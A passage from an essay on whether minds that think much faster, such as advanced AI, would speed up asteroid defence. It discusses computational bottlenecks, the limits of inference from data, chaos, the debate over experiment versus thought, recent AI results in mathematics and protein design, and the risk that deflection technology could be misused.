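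A calculation's *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, and it limits how much extra processors can help. Adding up a thousand numbers takes one processor 999 additions, but 500 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Sandberg gives the motion of three bodies pulling on each other as an example of a problem that is hard to divide this way, because each moment depends on the last. Calculating an asteroid's path is a similar problem. Astronomers can follow thousands of possible orbits at once, but they have to follow each one from beginning to end. Sandberg adds that people often find a way to get a good enough answer with less computation, so a long critical path may come from the method rather than the problem.

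Sandberg estimates that today's computers could switch about a hundred thousand times faster before the energy involved began to tear ordinary matter apart. But he thinks that in a world of fast computers, waiting for information would usually delay decisions more than computation would. Anyone can decide earlier by accepting more uncertainty. Faster computation wouldn't have shown in the first few weeks whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss Earth, because telescopes hadn't yet seen enough of its path. At *k* = 1,000, four weeks of waiting would have felt like 77 years.

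### A larger world

Signals also seem slower to a fast mind. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. At *k* = 1,000,000, that is eighteen and a half subjective hours, so a mind that sends a question to the other side of the planet waits at least a day and a half for the answer. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, which raises the wait to more than two days.

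Physical travel is far worse. Even at *k* = 1,000, an engineer would experience a twelve-hour flight to a launch site as lasting well over a year.

These delays are long for the people waiting, but they use up little of the calendar time before the asteroid arrives. At *k* = 1,000,000, a thousand questions and answers between opposite sides of the world take only about two calendar minutes. The travel times in the mission plan stay the same.

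The delays might also make it harder for the civilisation to stay united. The essay on subjective relativity mentioned earlier compares a large speed-up to the world growing, with local groups developing new ideas much faster than they can share them. Sandberg makes a similar point about empires, which can't hold together if a rebellious province has time to prepare its defences before the army arrives. The usual solution is to give local governors more power, but a large asteroid defence needs factories and launch sites in many places to follow one plan for years. At *k* = 1,000, five years of building and flying would give people 5,000 subjective years to change their minds about the plan, so the civilisation may need institutions more durable than any that humans have managed.

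### Estimating one technology at a time

Arguments about superintelligence often jump from very fast minds to very advanced machines without asking how long the machines would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a procedure for filling this gap:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
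3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as a precedent. In 1903 he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket got to space. It also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described satellites relaying signals around the world about 19 years before they did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successes, and that a full list of failed predictions might look much less encouraging.

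Even if nobody can predict what a mind far beyond ours would invent, a lower bound on what it could build can still be useful. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, then a billion much cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the disagreement is at least narrowed to whether the cleverer ones could. This approach is sensible, but while it can show that a technology is within reach, it can't rule out a better mind getting there by another route.

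The only public example Epoch AI could find is Damon Binder's study of energy production after the arrival of human-level AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

We can apply the same procedure to asteroid defence, where the technology might be a fleet of 35,000 ten-tonne impactors, enough to deflect a 10-kilometre asteroid if they hit it ten years before it would reach Earth. Suppose a civilisation can build 35 a year. To build the fleet in a year, it would need a thousand times that capacity, which takes about ten doublings. If industry doubled every year, that would take ten years. If it doubled every four weeks, it would take about nine months. How quickly machines can build more machines therefore matters much more than whether the engineers think a thousand or a million times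 faster than we do. Binder's result makes very fast growth more believable, but it concerns solar power rather than rockets, and it assumes the robots already exist.

### Three imaginary companies

The best-developed attempt to work out how much a whole field would speed up with faster thinking is about AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies. They have the same total amount of computing, equal to running one H100 (a widely used AI chip) for 10 million years, but differ in how much time and talent they have.

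| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | A mixture, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers working 50 times as fast as people. (The 50 includes a factor of three for never going home, and something for better coordination, so the speed-up in thinking itself is less than 17.)

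Greenblatt and Lifland expect most readers to agree that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue that it should bring at least a tenfold gain, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra time to think would help NormalCorp so much less than it would help SlowCorp.

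The time budget may explain this. The ten-year asteroid mission is half thinking and half acting. If the planners thought 50 times more slowly, it would take 255 years, about 25 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take just over five years, about half as long. Faster thinking saves little more time once acting takes up most of what remains, while slower thinking always lengthens the mission.

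Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection. A farmer with a hundred times less water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land wouldn't help much. They doubt that AI research has reached such a point, because the computing power behind it grew more than ten-millionfold in about twelve years and kept being useful. They also imagine aliens 50 times slower than we are who think that speeding up to our level wouldn't help much. The aliens would be wrong, and we may be making the same mistake about speeds above ours. This is a good reason not to assume we have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

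Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised other difficulties. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in its week. It would probably flounder, because AI companies are organised around a very different ratio of people to chips. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these constraints would have found ways to cope, so its handicap would be smaller, and we should infer a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. Another commenter worried that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold gain more likely than a twentyfold one.

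The most serious objection was that progress may depend on how many experiments researchers can run on models nearly as large as the largest ones. Each of these experiments has required more computing power as the models have grown, so the extra computing power may not have let researchers run many more of them. In that case, Greenblatt and Lifland's historical evidence would be much weaker. Greenblatt replied that AI researchers could work on smaller models and run many more experiments on those.

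Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI development. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as the price of each changed. A value above 1 means extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, and a value near 0 means they can't make up for it at all. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power and −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

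The answer depends almost entirely on which model is right, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell with only 27 observations. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour if AI can do only part of the research.

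The twentyfold estimate is demanding. With the same research plan, AutomatedCorp can reach it only if no more than a twentieth of NormalCorp's time goes on things that faster, better and more numerous researchers can't shorten. That may be true of AI research, which mostly takes place inside computers, but in the twelve-year asteroid plan the equivalent share is half.

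## How far thinking can replace observation and experiment

The twelve-year asteroid plan left open how much testing and measuring a clever enough mind could skip by working out the results in advance. Some writers on superintelligence expect such a mind could skip a great deal, because they think people learn far too little from what they have observed.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim of this kind in *That Alien Message*, the story in which humans work out another universe's physics from a few pictures. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, or perhaps by the first if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass. General relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though the superintelligence might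 still consider Newton's simpler theory more likely.

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is *Bayesian*, meaning that it gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. He accepts a limit on how quickly it can narrow down the hypotheses, because nobody can expect one extra bit of data, a single yes or no, to remove more than half of the remaining probability.

The limit is easy to derive if every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the bit. Suppose the hypotheses that predict "yes" have a total probability of *p*. A "yes" then has probability *p* and eliminates the other hypotheses, which have a total probability of 1 − *p*. A "no" has probability 1 − *p* and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted "yes". The expected probability eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a half, reached only when *p* is a half. A surprising answer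 can eliminate far more than that, but is rare.

Even within this limit, 20 bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and the first picture in the story contains more than four million bits. If a computer program 1,000 bytes long could express general relativity, which is only a guess, 8,000 perfectly informative bits would distinguish it from every other program of that length. A single webcam frame holds many times that number, so Yudkowsky is right that the amount of data doesn't rule out his claim.

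He mentions two other limits, though: a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit contains no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A picture of an apple contains many bits about the apple's colour, but how many it contains about gravity is disputed.

### What the frames leave out

A computational physicist writing as titotal examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), and granted that the first few video frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch shifts more than its edges, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the object is speeding up. But later frames soon add less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

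In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the video seems to show the opposite, because two apples dropped side by side fall to the ground without visibly moving towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual pull would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

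Averaging over many videos would reduce the error from random gusts, but only slowly, because detecting a signal a hundred times fainter takes 10,000 times as many frames. It wouldn't help at all if the air between two apples always tended to draw them together. Henry Cavendish was able to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century because he built equipment for it, with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal argues that videos made for other purposes wouldn't happen to show such an experiment.

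The video also fits many other explanations of the fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract things through some property other than mass. A reasoner who prefers simple hypotheses has little reason to favour the correct explanation, which requires an object that is outside the picture and about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it.

Choosing between Newton and Einstein is harder still. For an apple that falls one metre, the two theories differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, or a millionth of a pixel if the frame is a metre high and a thousand pixels tall. Bayes's rule shows what follows:

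new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames if Einstein is right / probability of the frames if Newton is right)

The fraction is almost exactly 1. If the superintelligence starts by thinking Newton's theory is a million times more probable than general relativity, because Newton's is simpler, it will still think so after three frames or three million. As titotal points out, astronomers needed very precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun to tell the two theories apart.

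Yudkowsky can answer that he claimed only that the theory would be under consideration. His theoretical ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, a method that would take every hypothesis a computer could run, give simpler ones more weight, and update them all with unlimited computing power. General relativity would then be under consideration by the third frame, as he claimed, but the footage of the apple would have very little to do with it, because the theory would already have been included before the first frame.

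A defender could also say that a real picture shows more than an apple, including light, shadows, and solid objects that don't fall apart, and that a theory deep enough to explain all of these might include relativistic gravity. Perhaps so, but the superintelligence would have to find that theory from the same few frames, and work out that it was looking through a camera on the surface of a planet. titotal illustrates how such a deduction could go wrong by asking readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then revealing that both are computer graphics. The programs behind them contain no general relativity, so anyone who had deduced it from those pictures would have been wrong about the world in them.

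This criticism doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people use evidence inefficiently, but titotal does show that a large amount of data may contain almost no information about the question at hand. The same is true of data on a newly found asteroid. In the earlier example, where the strip of possible positions is a hundred Earths long, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the Earth-sized part the asteroid will pass through. The telescope images already contain millions of bits, but astronomers can't get the seven bits they need until the asteroid has moved further along its orbit or a radar dish has measured it.

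### When small errors grow

Better measurements greatly improve some predictions but barely improve others. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence might not do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well. The paper uses chaos to identify tasks that are too hard. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a prediction that starts out nearly perfect soon becomes useless.

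A simplified game of pinball shows how this happens. Three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand on a frictionless table with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them, and a ball bounces from one to another. Imagine two possible paths for the ball that start a tiny distance *d* apart:

1. The paths meet the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
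2. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart, which here is 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. Suppose somebody knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. After 12 bounces the uncertainty grows to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so they can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

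To predict one more bounce, they would need to measure the starting position five times more precisely. Improving the measurement from a thousandth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, which is 10,000 times better, gains fewer than six bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents them from going much further, because measuring the position more precisely makes the ball's speed less certain. The calculation is simple geometry, so a cleverer player has no advantage.

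Weather behaves similarly. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on past records for the same place. Forecasts have improved steadily over the years, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem was getting exponentially harder.

Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns like this that people have missed. Some chaotic systems are harder to predict, because their statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

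The brain may also be chaotic enough to matter. If so, a copy of a brain on a computer, Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind, would be harder to build than it sounds. Manipulating people through long chains of events would also be harder. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI says something to you that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a sequence of events that no human could follow. If small uncertainties grow at each step, the AI couldn't follow the sequence far either.

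Critics accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to arguments of this kind, agrees that chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict, but says that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking a superintelligence for plans, because it could choose ones that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Good pinball players do something similar by avoiding the discs when they can, trapping the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp.

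Fast minds have an advantage here because they can correct errors before the errors grow. A player who had to choose the ball's whole path in advance would need atomic precision for 12 bounces. If the player could see the ball and nudge the table after every bounce, each nudge would only have to correct the error from one bounce. Controlling a chaotic system can therefore be much easier than predicting it, provided there is a physical way to influence it.

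### An asteroid before and after a close pass

Asteroids are unusually predictable between encounters with planets. By the rule of thumb for deflection, an error of a tenth of a millimetre a second in an asteroid's speed makes its predicted position wrong by about 9.5 kilometres after a year, 95 kilometres after ten years and 950 kilometres after a century, which is still much less than the width of the Earth. The error grows roughly in proportion to time, so measuring the speed twice as precisely lets astronomers predict about twice as far ahead, whereas in pinball it would add less than half a bounce.

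A close pass by a planet magnifies small differences in an asteroid's path. The planet's gravity bends the path more the closer the asteroid comes, so two paths that were almost the same before the pass leave in different directions. Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth in 2029, approaching at about 6 kilometres a second relative to Earth before gravity speeds it up. On those figures, a difference of one kilometre in where it passes changes its velocity afterwards by about 5 centimetres a second. A year later, that could shift its position by as much as 5,000 kilometres.

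An uncertainty of 100 kilometres before the pass could therefore grow to half a million kilometres within a year after it, which is why the radar measurements of 2021 mattered so much. Another close pass would multiply the error again.

Thinking faster doesn't reduce these errors. An astronomer with a thousand subjective years to study the same observations would calculate the range of possible paths perfectly and still not know which one the asteroid would follow. The same sensitivity could help defenders deflect an asteroid. If they reach it before its close pass and shift it by a kilometre, the pass may increase that shift to thousands of kilometres. But they would need to know its path well enough to be sure they weren't pushing it towards Earth.

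### When there is no shortcut

Prediction might be slow even with perfect measurements. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step.

His best-known examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. In one that he calls Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the next colour is black when either the cell or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the next colour is black only when both of the others are white. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the millionth cell in that column is to compute a million rows.

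The starting row and the rule are known exactly, so this difficulty, unlike chaos, doesn't come from measurement errors. A mind or computer that works a thousand times faster reaches the millionth row a thousand times sooner. A mind that was cleverer but no faster would gain nothing unless it found a shortcut. It is hard to prove that no shortcut exists, so "irreducible" may sometimes mean only that nobody has found one yet.

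Irreducibility hardly matters for an asteroid's path. If only the Sun pulled on the asteroid, a formula would give its position on any date. The planets pull on it too, so astronomers have to calculate its path in steps, but an ordinary computer can get through decades of steps very quickly. The effect of hitting the asteroid is harder to calculate. A heap of rubble 150 metres across contains an enormous number of stones and grains, and a computer may take much longer to follow them all through a collision than the collision itself takes. At that level of detail, hitting a test asteroid could be the fastest way to find the result, and it would also show what the heap was made of.

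### Thinkism

When Kevin Kelly wrote about "thinkism", he was arguing against predictions that superhuman AI would soon end ageing. He says that no mind, however intelligent, can discover how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the answer. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

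Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* breaks the problem down further. He lists five things that can limit what extra intelligence achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machines all take their own time
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaotic systems that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can
- constraints from humans, such as laws, and people's unwillingness to change their habits
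- the laws of physics

All five affect asteroid defence. A spacecraft takes years to arrive, nobody knows the asteroid's mass without measuring it, and the debris from an impact is hard to predict. Treaties restrict nuclear explosions in space, and deflecting a billion tonnes of rock takes a certain amount of momentum, however intelligent the people planning it are.

Despite this list, Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, this roughly tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten take up no more than about a tenth of today's timetable. Kelly would presumably put their share much higher. Both men accept that experiments take time, but they disagree about how many a better mind would need and how long each would have to take.

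Kelly's argument is strongest when the necessary facts have not been observed. Nobody could have learned the density of Dimorphos by reading, for example, because nobody had measured it. His argument is weaker when he assumes that the existing literature can't contain the answer to a problem like ageing. He may be right, but he doesn't show it, and showing it would be difficult without working out everything the literature implies.

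### Getting more from each experiment

Supporters of faster progress reply that better minds would choose better experiments. Suppose one of a spacecraft's 1,024 parts is faulty. Each test takes a month and shows whether a chosen group of parts contains the faulty one. Engineers who test the parts one at a time could need 1,023 tests, or about 85 years. If they test half of the remaining parts each time, they need ten tests, or ten months.

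They can do better still by running the tests at the same time. They number the parts from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so that each number has ten digits, all 0 or 1. The first test covers every part with a 1 as its first digit, the second covers every part with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The ten results, read in order as digits, give the number of the faulty part. The search now takes one month instead of 85 years, although each test takes as long as before.

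After that, further cleverness doesn't help. Under the halving limit that Yudkowsky describes, it takes at least ten yes-or-no answers to guarantee finding one part in 1,024, and any plan that includes a test takes at least a month. The engineers also have to be right that exactly one part on their list is faulty. If the cause is something they haven't thought of, such as vibration from the launch, their ten answers may point to a part that works.

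Simulation could also remove the month, if the engineers understood the parts well enough. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what people put into it. The simulations run before DART's impact gave different estimates of how much the debris would add to the push, largely because the researchers had to guess what the asteroid was like inside. With more computing, they could have worked out more exactly what each guess implied, but they still wouldn't have known which guess was right.

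A third reply is that the answer may already be in old data. In 2024, for example, the Asteroid Institute, a research group in California, and its partners announced that they had found about 27,500 likely new asteroids in archived telescope images. Astronomers had taken the images years earlier for other reasons. The asteroids were found with a new program that could link faint dots from different nights into orbits. If one of those asteroids had been dangerous, better computing would have increased the lead time without a new telescope.

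Amodei's example is CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A mind that had read and remembered everything might have seen this sooner, but it would still have needed a laboratory to make the editing work.

Astronomy shows how far this kind of reasoning can go and how it can fail. Astronomers had known for years that Uranus wasn't quite following its predicted path. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, so he proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Einstein later explained the discrepancy with general relativity.

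Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, and only telescope observations showed which conclusion was correct. A greater mind might have thought of Einstein's explanation as well as the missing planet, and could then have told astronomers which observation would decide between them. That seems the most likely way for better thinking to save time on experiments. Nobody knows how much time it would save in general, because nobody can list the ideas that people have not yet had.

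### Proofs and proteins

Results from 2026 allow a rough test. AI has made rapid progress in mathematics, where all the information needed for a proof is already in the axioms. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had helped to find the proof, which was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it was correct. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

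Protein design also relies heavily on calculation, but only laboratory tests can show whether a design works. A *binder* is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Finding one is an early step in developing some drugs. The *hit rate* is the share of tested designs that bind. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the protein's building blocks, and chose which designs to test.

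The laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 of them bound, a hit rate of 10.9 per cent. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised AI program for designing proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical for the industry. GPT-6.2's hit rate was therefore ordinary for the field, though it is remarkable that a general-purpose model could do the work at all.

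Anthropic had reported higher rates three months earlier. In its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs bound, depending on how the company set up the task. For one target, the protein RBX1, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (Constantin, 2026) gives a best hit rate of 40 per cent for Claude and 3.7 per cent for people who entered an earlier open competition. Adaptyv Bio, which ran the competition and tested Claude's designs, found a smaller relative gap for another target, TREM2, with 80 per cent for Claude and 38.3 per cent for its competitors.

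A laboratory can test many designs together, so these hit rates matter less than they might seem to. The last column of the table shows roughly how many designs it would need to test for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one binder, if each design succeeded or failed independently.

| Designer | Targets | Hit rate | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entrants | RBX1 | 3.7% | 60 |
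| GPT-6.2, with specialised models | Five targets | 10.9% | 20 |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | Several targets | 19% | 11 |
| Claude, using specialised tools | All targets tested | 26.8% | 8 |
| Claude, one target at a time | RBX1 | 40% | 5 |

Only the two RBX1 rows compare results for the same target, and the competition entrants had older tools because they competed earlier. Designs for the same target also don't succeed or fail independently. Claude's success rate varied from 0 to 90 per cent between targets, and extra designs might never have helped with the hardest one. But for a typical target, a laboratory that can test 60 designs in one batch would probably get a binder at any of these rates. A higher success rate would reduce the cost more than the calendar time.

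It is also unclear how much of Claude's success came from better thinking. Wilke (2026) notes in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* that Claude ran the same kinds of design programs that human experts use and followed 16,000 words of expert instructions. The targets were well known, so Claude might have found useful settings in published work. He doubts that extra computing explains the result, since leading research groups use similar amounts.

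Two days later, Wilke offered a simpler explanation in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*. A protein designer had pointed out that Claude had been instructed to score its designs with ESMFold2, a new model that was faster and more accurate than the alternatives. If that is right, Claude beat the earlier competitors mainly because it had a better tool for predicting which designs would bind.

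Such tools support both sides of the argument about thinkism. They show that existing data on protein structures and sequences implied much more than people had worked out from it, but scientists had to spend decades collecting that data first. OpenAI's results suggest that it also helps to stay close to what scientists have already measured. 凤凰网 reports that when GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 70 per cent of the new sequences bound. This was an easier task because the starting molecules already worked.

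The 11 per cent hit rate in proteins is not comparable with a 100 per cent success rate in mathematics. Nobody publishes how many failed proofs an AI tries before it finds a correct one. The number could be enormous without affecting the result, because the computer rejects failures quickly and easily. Protein designers also use computers to discard many designs, but their programs make mistakes, and the hit rate measures how often the remaining designs work. If the programs were perfect, every design sent to the laboratory would bind, and testing would be only a formality.

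The contrast shows that thinking gets results fastest when people can check an answer without waiting for the physical world. It doesn't show that biology is beyond AI, or that the need for experiments will stay as great as it is now. RFdiffusion's 19 per cent success rate was about a hundred times that of an older method based on calculating physical energies. Better prediction has already spared researchers many failed experiments, and it may spare them many more.

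Asteroid defence has something in common with both fields. Calculating an orbit is nearly as dependable as mathematics once astronomers have good measurements, and engineers can check a planned course by computer as often as they like. Predicting how a particular heap of rubble will respond to a blow is more like predicting protein binding, except that nobody can test 60 asteroids in one batch. People who think a thousand times faster than we do would probably still have wanted a test like DART. Without one, they could avoid having to predict the response by sending several times as many impactors as they expected to need, which takes more rockets, or by using a gravity tractor, which takes more years but works whatever the asteroid is made of.

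## Whether a faster-progressing civilisation is a safer one

A civilisation has extra rockets and extra years only if it prepared before the asteroid warning came. A fast-progressing civilisation, meaning one that gains knowledge and technology quickly in calendar time, is more likely to have prepared. But progress also gives people new ways to destroy themselves, and these may be more dangerous than the asteroid.

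### Comfortable but static

Deutsch sees rapid progress as the best protection, especially against unforeseen dangers. People can't build a specific defence against something they haven't thought of. They can only build up general knowledge, wealth and the habit of finding and correcting mistakes, and hope to adapt these in time. Deutsch argues that people can do anything physics allows once they know how. If so, a civilisation that learns quickly should cope with more surprises than a slower one.

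He told Harris that he saw human history as "a long period of complete failure", in which people suffered for tens of thousands of years and hardly anything improved. He thinks rapid progress needs a tradition of criticism. Several societies started one, but only the European Enlightenment's has lasted.

Later in the conversation they discussed why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Deutsch speculated that most societies might settle into a static way of life, perhaps with a standard of living a million times better than ours. He said that a nearby supernova or something similar would eventually destroy such a society unless it acted to prevent this. But he saw a problem with this explanation, because people that comfortable would surely have learned about supernovae, and we would notice if they had built machines to suppress them.

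Deutsch was talking about tens or hundreds of millions of years. If a disaster of this kind happens once every 50 million years on average, a society that takes 10,000 years longer than necessary to prepare runs an extra risk of only one in 5,000. The supernova is therefore a good reason not to stop progress permanently, but only a weak reason to speed it up.

Deutsch does not claim that progress guarantees survival. He accepted that knowledge might "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". That possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on people to correct their mistakes, because no one would survive to correct such a mistake.

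### The deflection dilemma

People could misuse the knowledge needed for asteroid defence. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto one.

They compare how often the two dangers are likely to arise. An asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe, which they put at about 1.5 kilometres across, hits Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. The chance in any one century is therefore about one in 5,000, and even a perfect defence couldn't reduce the risk by more than that. So the defence makes the world safer only if the chance of somebody misusing it is below one in 5,000 a century, or one in 500,000 a year. If ten countries had the technology, the average chance of misuse per country would have to stay below one in five million a year.

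Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the chance of an impact. They had no data on asteroid weapons, so they argued from history. In 1945, for example, Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive. It is hard to see how anyone could show that every future government will be dependable enough to meet the one-in-five-million standard.

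An attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to pass close to Earth. Sagan and Ostro expected the hundred or so kilometre-sized asteroids known in 1994 to provide about one suitable pass a century. If astronomers found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might have to wait only a few years. An attacker could steer one candidate, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070 with about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives, equivalent to 50 B83 bombs.

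A survey of the sky therefore helps attackers as well as defenders. Sagan and Ostro still supported one, because it would cost only about $300 million over 30 years and would show whether any asteroid needed deflecting. They wanted to delay building deflection technology until a survey found a real threat, probably decades before impact. By then the technology would be cheaper and safer.

Later surveys strengthened their case for waiting. According to a calculation in Scientific American, once astronomers had found 98 per cent of the large near-Earth objects, one of the undiscovered ones would hit Earth only about once every five million years. Standing defences would then prevent even fewer disasters, but the danger of misuse would be unchanged.

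But waiting works only if the warning is long. Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets might account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, and that those from the outer Solar System might arrive with only a few months' warning. They thought an adequate defence against these comets was probably unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks. In the earlier twelve-year example, keeping finished spacecraft in storage saved more time than faster thinking, but Sagan and Ostro did not find a "launch-ready armada" reassuring.

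The forum essay *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad* describes a later version of their argument, which, like Deutsch's supernova, might explain why we see no aliens. In this version, species that never learn to deflect asteroids eventually die in an impact, and those that do learn eventually deflect one into their own planet, by accident or on purpose.

### Would anyone choose an asteroid?

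Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report from a charity that advises donors, argues that Sagan overstated the danger. A large asteroid would devastate the attacker's country as well as the victim's. Attackers would have to wait for a suitable one, could use it only once, and would find it hard to hide. It would also arrive slowly, giving the victims time to deflect it. The report quotes an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that an asteroid attack would take months at best.

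The report also argues that it is harder to steer an asteroid into Earth than away from it. If we ignore Earth's gravity, defenders need to shift an asteroid heading for Earth's centre by only one Earth radius, in either direction. If an asteroid is going to pass at the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, attackers must shift it by 60 radii, give or take one. That takes 60 times the push, accurate to within 2 per cent. Sagan and Ostro had said that the technical effort needed for the two tasks did not differ by orders of magnitude. This is roughly right for an asteroid that will pass within ten Earth radii, but such close passes are much rarer.

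These are good reasons for a government with ordinary military aims to choose a different weapon, but they apply less to people who want to kill everyone, including themselves. Founders Pledge answers that biological weapons would be much cheaper and easier for such people to get. That is probably true, but it makes the asteroid a minor worry only because progress has produced worse dangers.

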